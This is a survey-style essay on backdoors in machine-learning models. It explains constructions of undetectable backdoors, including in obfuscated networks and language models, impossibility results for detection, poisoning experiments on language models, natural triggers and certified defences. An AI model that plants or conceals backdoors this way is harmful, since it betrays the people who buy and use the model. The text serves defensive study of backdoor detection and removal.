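To hide a backdoor from white-box testers, the trainer needs weights that look exactly like honest ones. The paper achieves this for random Fourier features, a method that trains a network with one hidden layer. The weights $g_i$ of the hidden units are random draws from a bell curve, and the trainer never adjusts them. Each unit outputs a cosine, and training determines only how much each unit counts towards the answer:

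$$h(x) = \text{sign}\left(\sum_i w_i \cos\left(2\pi(g_i \cdot x + b_i)\right)\right)$$

The dishonest trainer draws the $g_i$ from a different distribution that depends on a secret vector $s$. For every unit, the product $g_i \cdot s$ is very close to half an odd number, such as 0.5 or 1.5. Adding $s$ to an input shifts the angle of each cosine by about half a turn, plus any whole turns, which reverses the cosine's sign. If $g_i \cdot x + b_i$ is 0.1, the unit's output is $\cos(36°) = 0.81$. Adding an $s$ with $g_i \cdot s = 1.5$ raises the sum to 1.6 and changes the output to $-0.81$. Every term changes sign, so the total does too, and the classifier gives the opposite answer.

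To anyone who doesn't know $s$, the weights look like ordinary draws from a bell curve. Telling the two distributions apart is at least as hard as finding approximately shortest vectors in a lattice, a regular grid of points in many dimensions. Cryptographers believe this problem is hard even for quantum computers and have built encryption schemes that rely on its difficulty.

The trainer is otherwise honest. It uses the client's data, runs the agreed algorithm and can even hand over the random numbers afterwards. No efficient detection method, including spectral signatures, can work here unless it also solves the lattice problem.

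The paper gives a similar construction for networks with one hidden layer of ReLU units, which output zero when their input is negative. Its security depends on the difficulty of sparse principal component analysis, or finding a faint pattern that affects only a few of many variables. That difficulty in turn depends on the difficulty of finding a planted clique, a group of mutually connected points hidden in a large random graph.

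The same small change triggers the backdoor in the cosine network on every input, so the network fails the requirement of having no working trigger. The theorem rules out an efficient search that finds such changes only in backdoored networks, because that search would distinguish them from honestly trained ones. A search could still find the trigger if honestly trained networks had similar natural triggers, but it would then flag both kinds of network.

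In modern image classifiers, unlike in these networks, training adjusts every layer, which could disrupt a pattern in the initial random weights. The paper calls its result a proof of concept and leaves open whether such a backdoor can survive further training.

### Networks that the seller has scrambled

*Injecting Undetectable Backdoors in Obfuscated Neural Networks and Language Models* (Kalavasis, Sotiraki and colleagues, 2024) extends white-box undetectability to networks of any design. It considers sellers who obfuscate their networks, rewriting them to work as before but in a way nobody can understand. Honest sellers have reasons to do this, since readable weights can reveal trade secrets and parts of the training data.

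The method is indistinguishability obfuscation. If two programs always give the same answers, nobody can efficiently tell which of them an obfuscated version came from. This guarantee is not enough by itself because a backdoored network gives different answers on triggered inputs, so the theorem also assumes that one-way functions exist. Under both assumptions, a dishonest seller can train a network by any method, plant a backdoor and release an obfuscated version that no efficient test can distinguish from an obfuscated network without one. The backdoor is also non-replicable, unlike the one in the cosine network.

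The theorem compares one obfuscated network with another, so a seller cannot rely on it to hide a backdoor from a customer who insists on the original trained weights. Kalavasis and colleagues describe their constructions as purely theoretical and leave practical versions to later work.

| Backdoor | Networks covered | What the tester sees | Assumption |
|---|---|---|---|
| Signature check | Any | Answers to queries | One-way functions exist |
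| Tampered random numbers, cosine units | One hidden layer with fixed random weights | All weights and training data | Lattice problems are hard |
| Tampered random numbers, ReLU units | One hidden layer with fixed random weights | All weights and training data | Finding planted cliques is hard |
| Backdoor in an obfuscated network | Any, if honest sellers also obfuscate | All weights after obfuscation | One-way functions and indistinguishability obfuscation exist |

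### Too little data to recognise the poison

A tester with unlimited computing power could break all these constructions. But Pichler, Romanelli and colleagues (2024) prove in *On the (In)feasibility of ML Backdoor Detection as an Hypothesis Testing Problem* that such a tester can still fail for lack of data when the attacker poisons a training set.

In their setting, a coin toss decides whether a training set of $N$ examples is clean or poisoned. Clean examples come from a distribution $P_0$. In the poisoned case, a share $\gamma$ of the examples comes from another distribution $P_b$, which the attacker chooses. A detector is any rule that takes the trained model and some extra clean examples and guesses whether the training set was poisoned. Its error $\alpha$ is the probability that the guess is wrong, so random guessing has an error of one half.

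A universal detector must keep its error below a stated level for every allowed pair of $P_0$ and $P_b$, including pairs chosen by an attacker who knows the detector's rule. To make the task fair, Pichler and colleagues allow only pairs that overlap by at most $\beta$. If $\beta$ is 0.001, someone who knew both distributions could almost always tell whether an example was clean or poisoned.

They then help the detector by giving it the whole training set and exact knowledge of the clean distribution. Even so, its error can't be as low as $\alpha$ unless

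$$N \ge \sqrt{L\,(\beta|\mathcal{X}| - 1) + \tfrac{1}{4}L^2} \;-\; \tfrac{1}{2}L, \qquad L = -\log(2\alpha)$$

where $|\mathcal{X}|$ is the number of different examples that could exist. With infinitely many possible examples, no training set is large enough and the worst-case error is always one half. There are $256^{3072}$ possible images of CIFAR-10's size. With $\beta = 0.001$, a universal detector with a 10% error would need more than $10^{3697}$ training images, and CIFAR-10 has 50,000. For ImageNet the number is $10^{181252}$. Only very small tables of data escape, such as the Iris dataset of flower measurements, for which the bound is about ten examples.

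The proof resembles the birthday problem. Suppose that each of the $K$ possible images is equally likely to appear in clean data. The attacker secretly picks a random collection of $\beta K$ images and draws all the poison from it. This collection is so large that a realistic training set almost never contains the same image twice. Without repeats, draws from the secret collection look exactly like draws from all $K$ images. A detector therefore does no better than guessing on average over all the collections the attacker might have picked, so it does no better than guessing on at least one of them.

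This proof is less damaging to practical detectors than it appears from the numbers. If all possible images are equally likely, nearly all of them look like television static, whereas a detector for photographs has to deal with a much narrower range of clean data. The definition also requires only that poison differ from clean data, so the attacker in the proof does not have to teach the network a working trigger. An attacker who needs a useful backdoor has less freedom.

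Pichler and colleagues give a toy example in which the poison changes what the model learns. They generated 150 points in two dimensions and poisoned half of them. The detector checks whether the data's values along a single direction follow the expected distribution. The attacker, who knows the direction, shifts the poisoned points and reverses their labels so that the classifier's boundary moves but the distribution of those values stays the same. The detector found nothing unusual. This defeats a family of simple detectors, though at a far higher poisoning rate than attacks on image classifiers need.

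A defender can still detect known attacks because they do not have to consider every $P_b$. Suppose an attacker may have put a red square on 1% of the images, and no clean image has one. A defender who checks 500 random images for red squares will miss the attack with probability $0.99^{500}$, or about 0.7%, and will never raise a false alarm.

The defender doesn't always need to know the attack this precisely. A defender with the training set and enough clean examples can do almost as well as one who knows the attack, provided the range of possible clean and poisoned data is narrow enough that a program can learn from clean examples what counts as foreign. Pichler and colleagues conclude that detectors need assumptions about the data or the attacker. Khaddaj and colleagues reach a similar conclusion from their view of triggers as learned features.

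### Testing each input as it arrives

A defender may not need to know whether a model has a backdoor, as long as it can reject a triggered input when one arrives. Christiano, Hilton and colleagues (2024), in *Backdoor defense, learnability and obfuscation*, study this task as a game:

1. The attacker chooses a distribution of inputs and an original function $f$ from some class of functions.
2. Chance picks the trigger $x^*$, a single input from that distribution.
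3. The attacker chooses a backdoored function $f^*$ from the same class, which must differ from $f$ at $x^*$ but on no more than a share $\varepsilon$ of all inputs.
4. The defender receives either $f$ with a random input or $f^*$ with the trigger, and must say which.

The defender can see the whole function in both cases. The attacker can write $f^*$ directly rather than only poison data, but cannot choose the trigger. If the attacker could choose it, the defender's task would be hopeless, because the attacker could start with a function that already has an exception at some input and "backdoor" it by moving the exception elsewhere. Nobody could then tell which of the two functions was the original.

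If the defender has unlimited computing power, the best achievable probability of winning is

$$\max\left(\tfrac{1}{2},\; 1 - \Theta(d\,\varepsilon)\right)$$

where $\Theta$ means "up to a constant factor" and $d$ is the VC dimension of the class. This is the largest number of inputs to which functions in the class can give every possible combination of labels. It also determines how many examples someone needs to learn a function from the class, which is why defence in this setting is about as hard as learning.

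The defender's winning strategy is a kind of learning. The defender takes a small sample of the function's answers on other inputs, uses them to predict the answer on the suspicious input, and repeats this with new samples. If most predictions disagree with the actual answer, the defender rejects the input. The strategy works because the backdoor changes so few answers that most samples include none of the changed answers. The proof shows that the defender loses with probability at most about $15d\varepsilon$, where $d$ is the VC dimension. With $d = 1{,}000$ and $\varepsilon$ at one in a million, that is 1.5%. But the VC dimension of neural networks grows with the number of weights, and for $d$ in the millions the same $\varepsilon$ gives no guarantee.

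With limited computing time, the defender can still protect any class of functions that a computer can learn efficiently. Sometimes defence is even easier than learning. A decision tree classifies an input by a series of yes-or-no questions, and if all inputs are equally likely, each question sends half of the remaining inputs down each branch. Suppose that a tree has at most 1,000 leaves and that the backdoor changes the tree's output on at most one input in $2^{40}$. The trigger must then pass through at least 20 questions in either the original or the altered tree. Fewer than 0.1% of random inputs get that deep in the original, so the trigger almost certainly does so in the altered tree. The defender only has to count the questions on the input's path and reject the input if there are 20 or more.

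The defender loses when the class includes all programs of reasonable size, which Christiano and colleagues represent as Boolean circuits. They again assume one-way functions and indistinguishability obfuscation. In their proof, the original function's answers look random to anyone without a secret key. The attacker changes the answer at a single input, $x^*$, and replaces the key with one that works on every other input but contains no information about the correct answer at $x^*$. Obfuscation hides that the program treats one input differently, so the defender can do at most negligibly better than guessing.

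Neural networks can compute any Boolean circuit, so an attacker who can write an arbitrary network can use any method of hiding a backdoor in a circuit. It is less clear whether an attacker can do this with simpler functions. Christiano and colleagues leave open whether defenders can efficiently protect circuits with few layers.

### Backdoors that enter only through labels

An attacker who only poisons data can't write the network's weights directly and has to rely on training to install the backdoor. Kaneko (2026) argues in *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* that such a backdoor therefore lacks cryptographic protection. He represents the backdoor as a rule $V$ that decides whether an input is a trigger. He calls the backdoor cryptographically protected if the attacker can install $V$ efficiently but no efficient defender can work out $V$, even approximately, from labelled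 examples.

The theorem applies when information about $V$ reaches the model only through the labels of training examples. The attacker may choose the distribution of the inputs, for instance so that many carry the trigger, and may run the training. But the training inputs must come from the same distribution as the inputs on which the backdoor must later work. The attacker also may not adapt the random numbers or the network's structure to $V$.

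The proof of the central lemma uses the poisoning attack itself to learn the backdoor's rule $V$. An efficient program can run the attacker's training procedure on the attacker's labelled examples, then predict $V$ on any new input by checking whether the resulting model's backdoor fires. Its predictions are exactly as accurate as the backdoor. Poisoning therefore cannot install a rule that no efficient program can learn.

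A defender with as many labelled examples as the attacker used could therefore run the same procedure and obtain an equally accurate version of $V$. This procedure could not produce a signature check, because nobody can learn to recognise valid signatures from labelled examples if the secret behind the rule stays hidden.

 That holds for schemes in which valid signatures look random to anyone without the key for checking them.

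Kaneko tested the argument on four language models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. The inputs were lists of 16 numbers between 0 and 1,023, and the backdoor made the model reply with a fixed sentence. Under the easy rule, a list triggered the backdoor if the number in one secret position was at least 512. The hard rule multiplied each number by a secret weight, added the results and used the remainder after division by 1,024. Gradient-based training, the standard way to train networks, is known to fail on rules of this kind.

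With 10,000 triggers in the training data, the attackers' models followed the easy rule on new inputs with 86–94% accuracy, compared with 50% for guessing. Defenders with the same number of labelled examples reached 85–93%. Under the hard rule, attackers and defenders scored 48–51%. The attackers' models still classified 82–87% of their own training examples correctly, so they had memorised many examples without learning the rule. In a further test on three published attacks on text models, the attackers averaged 79–90% and the defenders 80–88%.

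The result is narrower than the paper's title suggests. A defender needs labelled examples of triggered inputs, and someone who has just downloaded an image classifier usually has none. Kaneko tried to get around this by proposing likely triggers with an existing trigger-reconstruction method and recording how the backdoored model responded. This worked for rules that required up to eight secret strings to appear in a text, using somewhat more examples than the attacker had used, but most runs with ten strings failed.

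The theorem also does not cover poison that the attacker optimises through the images themselves. Most clean-label attacks seem to fall outside it too, because their poisoned training images all belong to the target class, while the trigger later has to work on images from other classes, so the two sets come from different distributions.

It is also harder to see whether a backdoor has fired in an image classifier than in the language-model experiments, where the model replied with a fixed sentence that anyone could recognize. If a classifier answers "cat", the cause may be a trigger or a cat, and the defender can't tell which without knowing what the image shows.

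### Detecting, reconstructing and removing a backdoor

Kaneko stresses that the theorem is about reconstructing a backdoor, which means finding a rule that recognises the inputs that activate it. This differs from detecting a backdoor (deciding whether a model has one), removing it (changing the model so that the trigger no longer works), and producing a working trigger. A defender can succeed at one of these tasks and fail at the others.

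With the signature backdoor, a defender who can read the network may be able to find the signature check and so detect the backdoor. The check recognises every triggered input, so a defender who finds it has also reconstructed the rule. The defender could then remove the backdoor by deleting the check, but still couldn't produce a single trigger.

The cosine network is almost the opposite case. No efficient test can detect its backdoor from the weights. But a defender who obtains one triggered input and its original can subtract one from the other to get the secret vector, and can then trigger the backdoor at will.

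Neural Cleanse detects backdoors by reconstructing their triggers, so it misses any backdoor whose trigger it can't reconstruct. A theorem that backdoors can't be detected, however, does not rule out removing them. *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* calls for defences that neutralise backdoors without detecting them, in response to its own results.

### What follows for image classifiers

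An attacker who controls only the data can't use the cryptographic constructions, because they require someone to write part of the network, choose its random numbers or obfuscate it. *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* suggests that data poisoning probably cannot be undetectable in the white-box sense, and cites the success of spectral signatures. That evidence is weaker now that Qi and colleagues have designed poison that spectral signatures mostly miss. But evading four detectors is much easier than evading every efficient test, and even that poison still differed somewhat from clean images.

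The theorem by Pichler and colleagues applies to this attacker and implies that no detector can be universal without assumptions about the data. Its proof doesn't use the fact that the images are photographs or that the trigger has to work. It is therefore still an open question whether some detector could catch every useful way of poisoning photographs. Until someone settles this, a defender who reports that a dataset has passed a test should say which kinds of attack the test covers.

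A buyer whose supplier controls training is in a worse position. If the buyer can only submit images and read the answers, the signature backdoor shows that no feasible amount of testing can rule out a backdoor. The same is true of a buyer who accepts an obfuscated network, if the assumptions behind obfuscation hold.

The theorems prove less about ordinary image classifiers with readable weights. The tampered random numbers work in networks with one hidden layer of fixed random weights. Someone who reads the weights carefully might notice a signature check, but it might also be hard to spot, since some signature checks fit into a network only four layers deep and could run alongside the layers of a normal classifier. No one has proved that such a backdoor would escape every efficient test, but no known test is guaranteed to find it.

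The buyer can avoid the problem by changing how the model is trained. A supplier can use cryptographic methods to prove that it ran an agreed training program on agreed data. To rule out the attack on the cosine network, the buyer must also provide the random numbers or have several parties generate them jointly. Producing the proof takes considerably more computation than the training itself. The approach also works only when the supplier just provides computing power, because a buyer who relies on the supplier to design the network and the training method has no agreed program to check against.

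## The view that a planted backdoor is no different from a learned feature

A cryptographic proof that a supplier ran the agreed training on the agreed data does not cover what the network learned from that data. Networks learn many regularities, or features, from their training images, such as fur, wheels or the grass behind cows. Khaddaj and colleagues argue that a trigger is another feature. A network learns that a red square means class 0 the same way it learns that antlers mean "deer", because both rules lower the training loss.

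Defences such as spectral signatures borrow from robust statistics, where most of the data come from a known kind of distribution, such as a bell curve. An outlier is a point that is very unlikely under that distribution. Nobody has a comparable description of photographs. Without one, a defender has no principled reason to treat red squares as foreign while accepting watermarks, sunglasses and odd backgrounds. On this view, any defence must assume something about the data or the attack.

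### Hats and tennis balls

To illustrate this, Khaddaj and colleagues generated images of hats with 3D software and pasted them onto some of ImageNet's cat pictures without changing the labels. Models trained on the result were more likely to predict "cat" when a hat appeared in a picture of something else. Every poisoned image was a correctly labelled picture of a cat in a hat, and an honest photographer could have taken similar pictures. The pasted hats look only somewhat realistic, but better editing could fix that.

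Their other example needs no tampering. ImageNet has a "tennis ball" class, and adding a tennis ball to a picture of something else can make an ordinary ImageNet model answer "tennis ball". This example is less convincing because the altered picture does contain a tennis ball. Deer antlers, which earlier researchers found to work on CIFAR-10 models, are a better example. A ship with antlers is still a ship, but the antlers make the model more likely to call it a deer.

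Attackers can also start from a feature that the clean images already contain. *Breaking the Stealth-Potency Trade-off in Clean-Image Backdoors with Generative Trigger Optimization* (2025) describes training a generative network to find a trigger that resembles natural variation among the images, so the attacker only has to falsify labels. The paper reports successful attacks at poisoning rates as low as 0.1%, which would be 50 images in a dataset the size of CIFAR-10. Unlike the cats in hats, these examples have wrong labels, which a careful human check could catch.

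### What existing defences assume

Khaddaj and colleagues sort existing defences by which of four kinds of assumption they make. One is latent separability, which Qi and colleagues' attacks violated. Another is about the trigger's form. Neural Cleanse, for example, looks for small triggers, but a hat can cover much of a picture without looking suspicious.

Other defences assume that poisoned examples don't help a network classify clean images. That is reasonable for an image of a bird labelled "ship", which teaches the network nothing true about ships. But an image of a cat in a hat labelled "cat" still helps the network learn to recognise cats, so clean-label attacks can violate the assumption.

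The remaining assumption, made by methods that certify predictions by training on separate parts of a dataset, is that the common features in the clean data are enough for good accuracy. A feature is common if more examples contain it than the attacker can poison. Many useful features are rare. If an attacker can poison 500 images, a classifier that no group of 500 images can influence also can't learn a dog breed that appears in only 200.

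### Looking for the strongest feature

A defender has to assume something about the trigger, and Khaddaj and colleagues propose assuming that it is the strongest feature in the dataset. They define a feature $\phi$ as any yes-or-no property of an image, and its support as the set of training examples that have it. In the red-square attack on CIFAR-10, the trigger's support is the 500 poisoned images.

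To measure strength, suppose that someone trains many models on random subsets of the data. Let $g_\phi(k)$ be the average output on images with the feature, for models that trained on exactly $k$ such images, not counting the image under test. The output here is a margin, which measures how strongly the model favours the image's training label over the alternatives. The feature's strength is the gain from one more example:

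$$s_\phi(k) = g_\phi(k+1) - g_\phi(k)$$

A rare dog breed is a strong feature because one more training photograph of it helps a model recognise the breed. Adding another photograph with grass in it changes very little.

Let $p$ be the number of training images with the trigger and $\alpha$ the share of the dataset that each model trains on, usually one half. The assumption is that the trigger $\phi_p$ is stronger, by some margin $\delta > 0$, than every other feature $\phi$ with the same amount of support:

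$$s_{\phi_p}(\alpha p) \ge \delta + s_\phi(\alpha p)$$

Khaddaj and colleagues justify this by what an attack has to achieve. A model trained without poison doesn't respond to the trigger, so $g_{\phi_p}(0)$ is low. A successful attack makes $g_{\phi_p}(p)$ high, so the output must rise somewhere in between. If it rises by 10 units over 500 images, at least one of those images must add 0.02 or more. But this doesn't guarantee the rise happens near $\alpha p$, where the detector measures it.

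The defender doesn't know which feature to measure, so the method first estimates how much each training image affects the output on every other. It trains 100,000 models on random halves of the dataset and fits a linear approximation, called a datamodel, for each image $z$. The weight $w_z[i]$ is the amount by which including training image $i$ raises the output on $z$. Images with the red square should have large weights for one another, because each makes a model more confident in the attacker's label for the rest. For a feature with support $\Phi$, the strength is approximately

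$$s_\phi(\alpha p) \approx \frac{1}{p}\sum_{z \in \Phi}\left(\text{average of } w_z[i] \text{ over } i \in \Phi \;-\; \text{average of } w_z[i] \text{ over } i \notin \Phi\right)$$

The defender then looks for the group of images with the highest value. If the trigger is the strongest feature by a wide enough margin, and the datamodels are accurate enough, that group is exactly the poisoned set. This has been proved, but finding the group exactly would take far too long, and the defender doesn't know $p$. Khaddaj and colleagues therefore start from a random group and swap images in and out as long as the value improves. They repeat this 1,000 times for each of several group sizes, give high scores to images that often appear in the final groups, and usually discard the 10% of images with the highest scores.

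They tested the method on eight attacks on CIFAR-10, with poisoning rates from 1.5% to 10%. After retraining, accuracy on triggered images was between 83% and 85% in every case, less than one percentage point below accuracy on clean images. For the first attack, accuracy on triggered images was only 20% with activation clustering and 31% with spectral signatures. The new method lowered clean accuracy by about 1.6 to 3.3 points, partly because it discards far more images than the attacker poisoned.

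Inverse Self-Paced Learning, an earlier defence that assumes poisoned examples don't help with clean ones, did roughly as well as the new method against seven of the eight attacks and lowered clean accuracy by less than one point. It even stopped two of the clean-label attacks that should have been its weakness. It did worse against a simpler clean-label attack at a 10% poisoning rate, with 71% accuracy on triggered images compared with 85% for the new method. So the new method's practical advantage over the best earlier defence is mostly this one case, and it requires 100,000 training runs.

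### When another feature is stronger

The assumption initially failed in one of the eight experiments. Khaddaj and colleagues tested it by using the true list of poisoned images to estimate the trigger's effect on every image, then measuring how often a poisoned image scored higher than a clean one. This happened at least 97% of the time in seven experiments, but only 61% of the time in the eighth, a dirty-label attack with 5% poison. Chance would be 50%.

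The method failed to detect the poison because there was too much of it. A random half of that dataset contains about 1,250 of the 2,500 poisoned images, which was enough for the network to learn the trigger fully. One more poisoned image added almost nothing, so the measured strength was close to zero. When Khaddaj and colleagues trained each model on 30% of the data instead, the figure rose to 99%. Another dirty-label attack with 5% poison didn't cause this problem, probably because the network learned its trigger more slowly.

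Khaddaj and colleagues could diagnose the failure because they knew which images were poisoned. A real defender could try several subset sizes, but would have to train another large set of models for each and wouldn't know which result to trust.

If a natural feature is stronger than the trigger at the chosen subset size, the method may discard the images that contain that feature and keep the poisoned ones. Khaddaj and colleagues reply that the stronger feature would itself make a better trigger, so a defender has no reason to remove the attacker's trigger first. That makes sense if the defender wants a classifier with no working trigger, but if the goal is a classifier with no planted trigger, the defense has failed and may also have removed useful data, such as the only images of a rare dog breed.

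### Working triggers in clean models

Tao and colleagues looked for natural backdoors in 56 downloaded, ordinarily trained models, 40 of which were image classifiers. They took 20 kinds of planted backdoor from the literature and searched for natural triggers of the same form. They found 315, with at least one in every model. Existing scanners, which look for planted triggers, found at most 65.

For the 20 CIFAR-10 classifiers, they tried five or six target classes per model and reported the highest success rate. They counted a natural trigger only if it was no larger than the planted trigger it imitated, using a measure of size suited to the type of trigger. The success rates include images that already belong to the target class, so the baseline is about 10%.

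| Form of the natural trigger | Average highest success rate |
|---|---|
| Half of the image replaced with another object | 99.95% |
| Faint change to the whole image | 95.5% |
| Small patch | 88.3% |
| Pattern blended over the image | 86.4% |
| Faint stripes | 68.7% |
| Colour filter | 68.0% |
| Patch adapted to each image | 57.7% |
| Slight warping (WaNet) | 31.5% |

The top row is weak evidence, because someone who sees half an aeroplane joined to half a car would not simply call it a car. This trigger barely meets Tao and colleagues' requirement that a person still recognise the original object. Patches and faint changes are better evidence. WaNet is the main exception, which Tao and colleagues attribute to its very specific twisting of lines, which doesn't occur in real pictures.

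They also found natural triggers, which no attacker had planted, in the frequency spectrum. A fixed change, mostly to the high frequencies, made 20 models assign an average of 89% of images to one class. In the image, the change looks like raindrops or ripples on water.

The training data seems to be the main cause. Tao and colleagues built triggers that worked on three CIFAR-10 models and tried them on five others with different architectures. Most of the triggers still worked on more than 70% of images, which suggests that the networks had learned similar superficial patterns from the same training images.

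Natural backdoors closely resemble universal adversarial perturbations. An adversarial perturbation is a small change to an image that makes a model misclassify it, and attackers usually compute a new one for each image. A universal perturbation is a single pattern that works on most images. The standard kind must be nearly invisible but can cause any wrong answer, whereas a natural backdoor must cause a chosen answer but can use a visible patch or a change of colour as its trigger. Universal perturbations show the same weakness in a more basic form, since one fixed change makes a classifier fail on many images even though nobody tampered with its training.

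Adversarial training, which trains a network on perturbed images so that it learns to resist them, helps somewhat. Tao and colleagues tested five ResNet50 networks adversarially trained on ImageNet with perturbations of increasing size. Patches within the size limit still succeeded more than 70% of the time against networks trained on small perturbations. Against the network trained on the largest perturbations, a patch had to exceed the limit to work, but that network's accuracy on clean images was only 56%, compared with 76% for ordinary training. Training on larger perturbations didn't always help against changes of colour and style, which succeeded on 20% of images in one network and 60% in another trained on perturbations three times as large.

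Retraining one CIFAR-10 model on the natural triggers cut the success rate of patches from 95% to 27% and lowered clean accuracy by only two points. But the half-image trigger still worked every time.

Tao and colleagues conclude that natural backdoors are as dangerous as planted ones, because an attacker can exploit either. If so, a buyer gains little from proof that a model has no planted trigger, since someone with the model's weights can search for a natural one. In the CIFAR-10 experiments, this search used 100 images. But all the image models in this 2022 study are convolutional networks, and the results don't show how easily an attacker could steer a current classifier.

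### What an attacker gains by planting a trigger

Unlike an attacker who searches for an existing trigger, one who plants a trigger can choose it in advance, use it without seeing the finished model and expect it to work almost every time. Natural patches succeeded on 88% of images on average, even with the most favourable of several target classes. An attacker without the weights can partly compensate by finding a patch on one model and using it on another, but Tao and colleagues showed this for models trained on the same public dataset, and it would be harder against a model trained on a company's private data.

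Ordinary objects illustrate the difference. In *Natural Backdoor Datasets*, Wenger, Bhattacharjee and colleagues (2022) searched ImageNet and another large photograph collection for objects that often appear next to other things, such as jeans, chairs and wheels. They then gave the photographs containing one of these objects the attacker's label, and did not need to edit the images because the object was already there to act as the trigger.

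These triggers look as natural as possible, yet they did not work on clean models. Without the false labels, none of the photographs with the trigger object received the attacker's label, but 68% did when 20% of the training data had false labels. The poisoning also lowered clean accuracy from 79% to 72%.

Detectors were nevertheless poor at recognising this poison, as one would expect from Khaddaj and colleagues' argument. Neural Cleanse identified the target class in 16% of the models, while activation clustering found 10% of the poisoned images and STRIP found 4%. Spectral signatures found 65%, but removing the images it flagged and retraining reduced the attack's success by only 4% on average. A third of the poison remained, which would be about 7% of the original training set.

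A planted trigger can also be secret. Anyone with the weights can look for a natural patch, including a defender who wants to train it away. But only the holder of the key can activate the signature backdoor from the previous section.

In theory, that backdoor can also require a much smaller change than an attack without one. For an input with $d$ values, the signature can occupy as few as about $d^\varepsilon$ of them, for any fixed $\varepsilon > 0$, while an attacker without a backdoor may have to change about $\sqrt{d}$. For random binary inputs, a small multiple of $\sqrt{d}$ changes is enough to move nearly any input into any class of reasonable size, and some classifiers require that many. The backdoor needs fewer changes only when $d$ is very large. For a CIFAR-10 image, $\sqrt{d}$ is about 55, far fewer than the 512 values that the signature in the earlier example occupies.

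The patch backdoors in experiments have no such advantage by construction. The planted ImageNet patch that Tao and colleagues examined was larger than the natural one, but this comparison is unfair to the attacker, who chose that size and might have succeeded with a smaller one.

### Telling planted triggers from natural ones

Liu, Shen and colleagues (2021), in *EX-RAY*, tried to distinguish natural triggers from planted ones, to reduce the false alarms that natural triggers cause in scanners. In one of their examples, a 25×25 patch that looks like the eyes and beak of a junco, another bird, makes a clean ImageNet model classify 78% of hummingbird pictures as "junco". They reason that a natural trigger should consist of features that already distinguish the two classes, while a planted one usually won't.

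Their method takes the trigger that a scanner has found and compares two sets of neurons in a late layer:

1. The set $M_1$ separates the original class from the target class. It is the smallest set whose activations, when swapped between hummingbird and junco pictures, make the network call the hummingbirds juncos and the juncos hummingbirds.
2. The set $M_2$ does the same for hummingbird pictures with and without the trigger.

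Each set is a list of numbers between 0 and 1, one per neuron, because the method may swap an activation only partly. A trigger counts as natural if the sets overlap enough:

$$\sum_i \min(M_1[i], M_2[i]) > \beta \cdot \min\left(\sum_i M_1[i],\; \sum_i M_2[i]\right)$$

Here $\beta$ is a threshold between 0 and 1. If the overlap is too small, the method also checks whether each set can substitute for the other.

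Liu and colleagues tested EX-RAY on models from TrojAI, a backdoor-detection competition run by the US research agency IARPA. In one round, 276 models had planted backdoors triggered by polygons, and 552 models were clean. A scanner called ABS flagged 254 of the backdoored models and 218 of the clean ones. With EX-RAY added, these numbers fell to 198 and 19. The share of flagged models that had a planted backdoor rose from 54% to 91%, but EX-RAY cleared 56 backdoored models that ABS had caught.

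EX-RAY misclassified one planted trigger, a red polygon, as natural because a red border happened to distinguish the target class from the original class. An attacker could exploit this kind of mistake. Liu and colleagues also tested an attacker who controls training and pushes the activations of triggered images towards those of the target class. When the push was strong enough to reduce clean accuracy from 89% to 82%, EX-RAY still detected the backdoored model, but it also flagged 65% of clean models.

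EX-RAY determines whether a trigger resembles the target class in the defender's clean images, so even when it works, it doesn't determine who put the trigger there. If those images show only bareheaded cats, a hat that makes the model predict "cat" will probably look planted, even if the model learned the link from unpoisoned photographs of cats in hats. Detecting it is still useful, because a rule linking hats to cats is worth removing whatever its origin.

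A planted backdoor may also respond to triggers the attacker never used. Abad, Franch and colleagues (2026), in *Removing the Trigger, Not the Backdoor*, measured the average shift that a planted trigger causes in a network's representations. They then searched for small changes to each image that cause a similar shift and produce the attacker's label. They report success rates above 90% for these changes, even after defences had reduced the original trigger's success to chance.

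These changes may not all use the backdoor. The formal definition of the "backdoor region" includes every representation that leads to the attacker's label, and a clean network has such representations too. An ordinary adversarial search that ignored the shift succeeded about as often. High success rates are therefore evidence of a surviving backdoor only if the same search does worse on a clean network.

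Liu and colleagues ran a small comparison of this kind. They took five clean CIFAR-10 models and five with planted backdoors, and repeatedly retrained them to ignore whatever triggers a scanner found. Initially, the triggers averaged 26 pixels in the clean models and 19 in the backdoored ones, a small difference. After the same amount of retraining, they averaged 60 pixels in the clean models and 97 in the backdoored ones, while clean accuracy fell by 2.8 and 1.0 points respectively. In this experiment, the planted triggers were much easier to remove than the natural ones.

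A larger version of that comparison could settle how much planting a trigger is worth. Researchers would train pairs of networks on the same images, one with poison and one without, and measure the highest success rate $A(r)$ that an attacker can reach with a trigger of size at most $r$. On the poisoned network, the attacker would use the planted trigger, since a search might miss a secret one. On the clean network, the attacker would have to find a trigger. The benefit of planting is then

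$$A_{\text{poisoned}}(r) - A_{\text{clean}}(r)$$

The comparison must cover current classifiers, with and without adversarial training, and attackers with different levels of access: the full weights, answers to queries, or only similar training data. If the difference is close to zero for triggers that people would overlook, proving that a model has no planted trigger provides little security. Existing results suggest that the difference depends on the attacker's access. An attacker with the weights can often find a natural patch that works nearly as well as a planted one, but an attacker who wants a pair of jeans to fool a model they can't access probably has to poison its training data.

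## The view that an attacker's influence should be bounded rather than detected

Planted triggers, natural triggers and legitimate features are hard to tell apart, and researchers who work on certificates try to avoid having to distinguish them. They bound how much a small number of training images can change a prediction, so the defender has to estimate how many images an attacker could have altered, but not how the attacker altered them.

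Hiding the poison therefore gains the attacker nothing. An image whose trigger leaves no trace in the pixels or the frequency spectrum counts as one altered image, just like an image with a crude red square and a false label. The defender also doesn't need the small set of clean images that most detectors require.

### One vote per part of the data

The simplest method is Deep Partition Aggregation (DPA), which Levine and Feizi published in 2021. The defender:

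1. assigns each training image to one of many separate parts by a fixed rule, such as a hash, a scrambled number computed from the image itself;
2. trains one model on each part, using nothing from the other parts;
3. labels a test image by a majority vote of the models.

With 250 parts, each model for CIFAR-10 learns from about 200 images. Suppose that 150 models label a test image "ship", 60 label it "truck" and the other 40 are split among the remaining classes. An attacker who adds or removes one training image affects one part, and so at most one vote. The most damaging change moves a vote from "ship" to "truck", which cuts the lead by two. After 44 such changes, "ship" still wins by 106 to 104. After 45, the two classes tie at 105, and "ship" wins if the tie-breaking rule favours it. Ties aside, if the winner has $v_a$ votes and the runner-up $v_b$, the result is safe against $k$ added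 or removed images whenever

$$k \le \frac{v_a - v_b}{2}$$

Replacing an image can do more damage. *A Certified Robustness Framework for Backdoor Poisoning Attacks using f-Divergences* (Rose and Oprea, 2026) points out that a changed image may hash to a different part, so that one part loses an image and another gains one. Each replacement can change two votes, so the same result is safe against only 22 replaced images.

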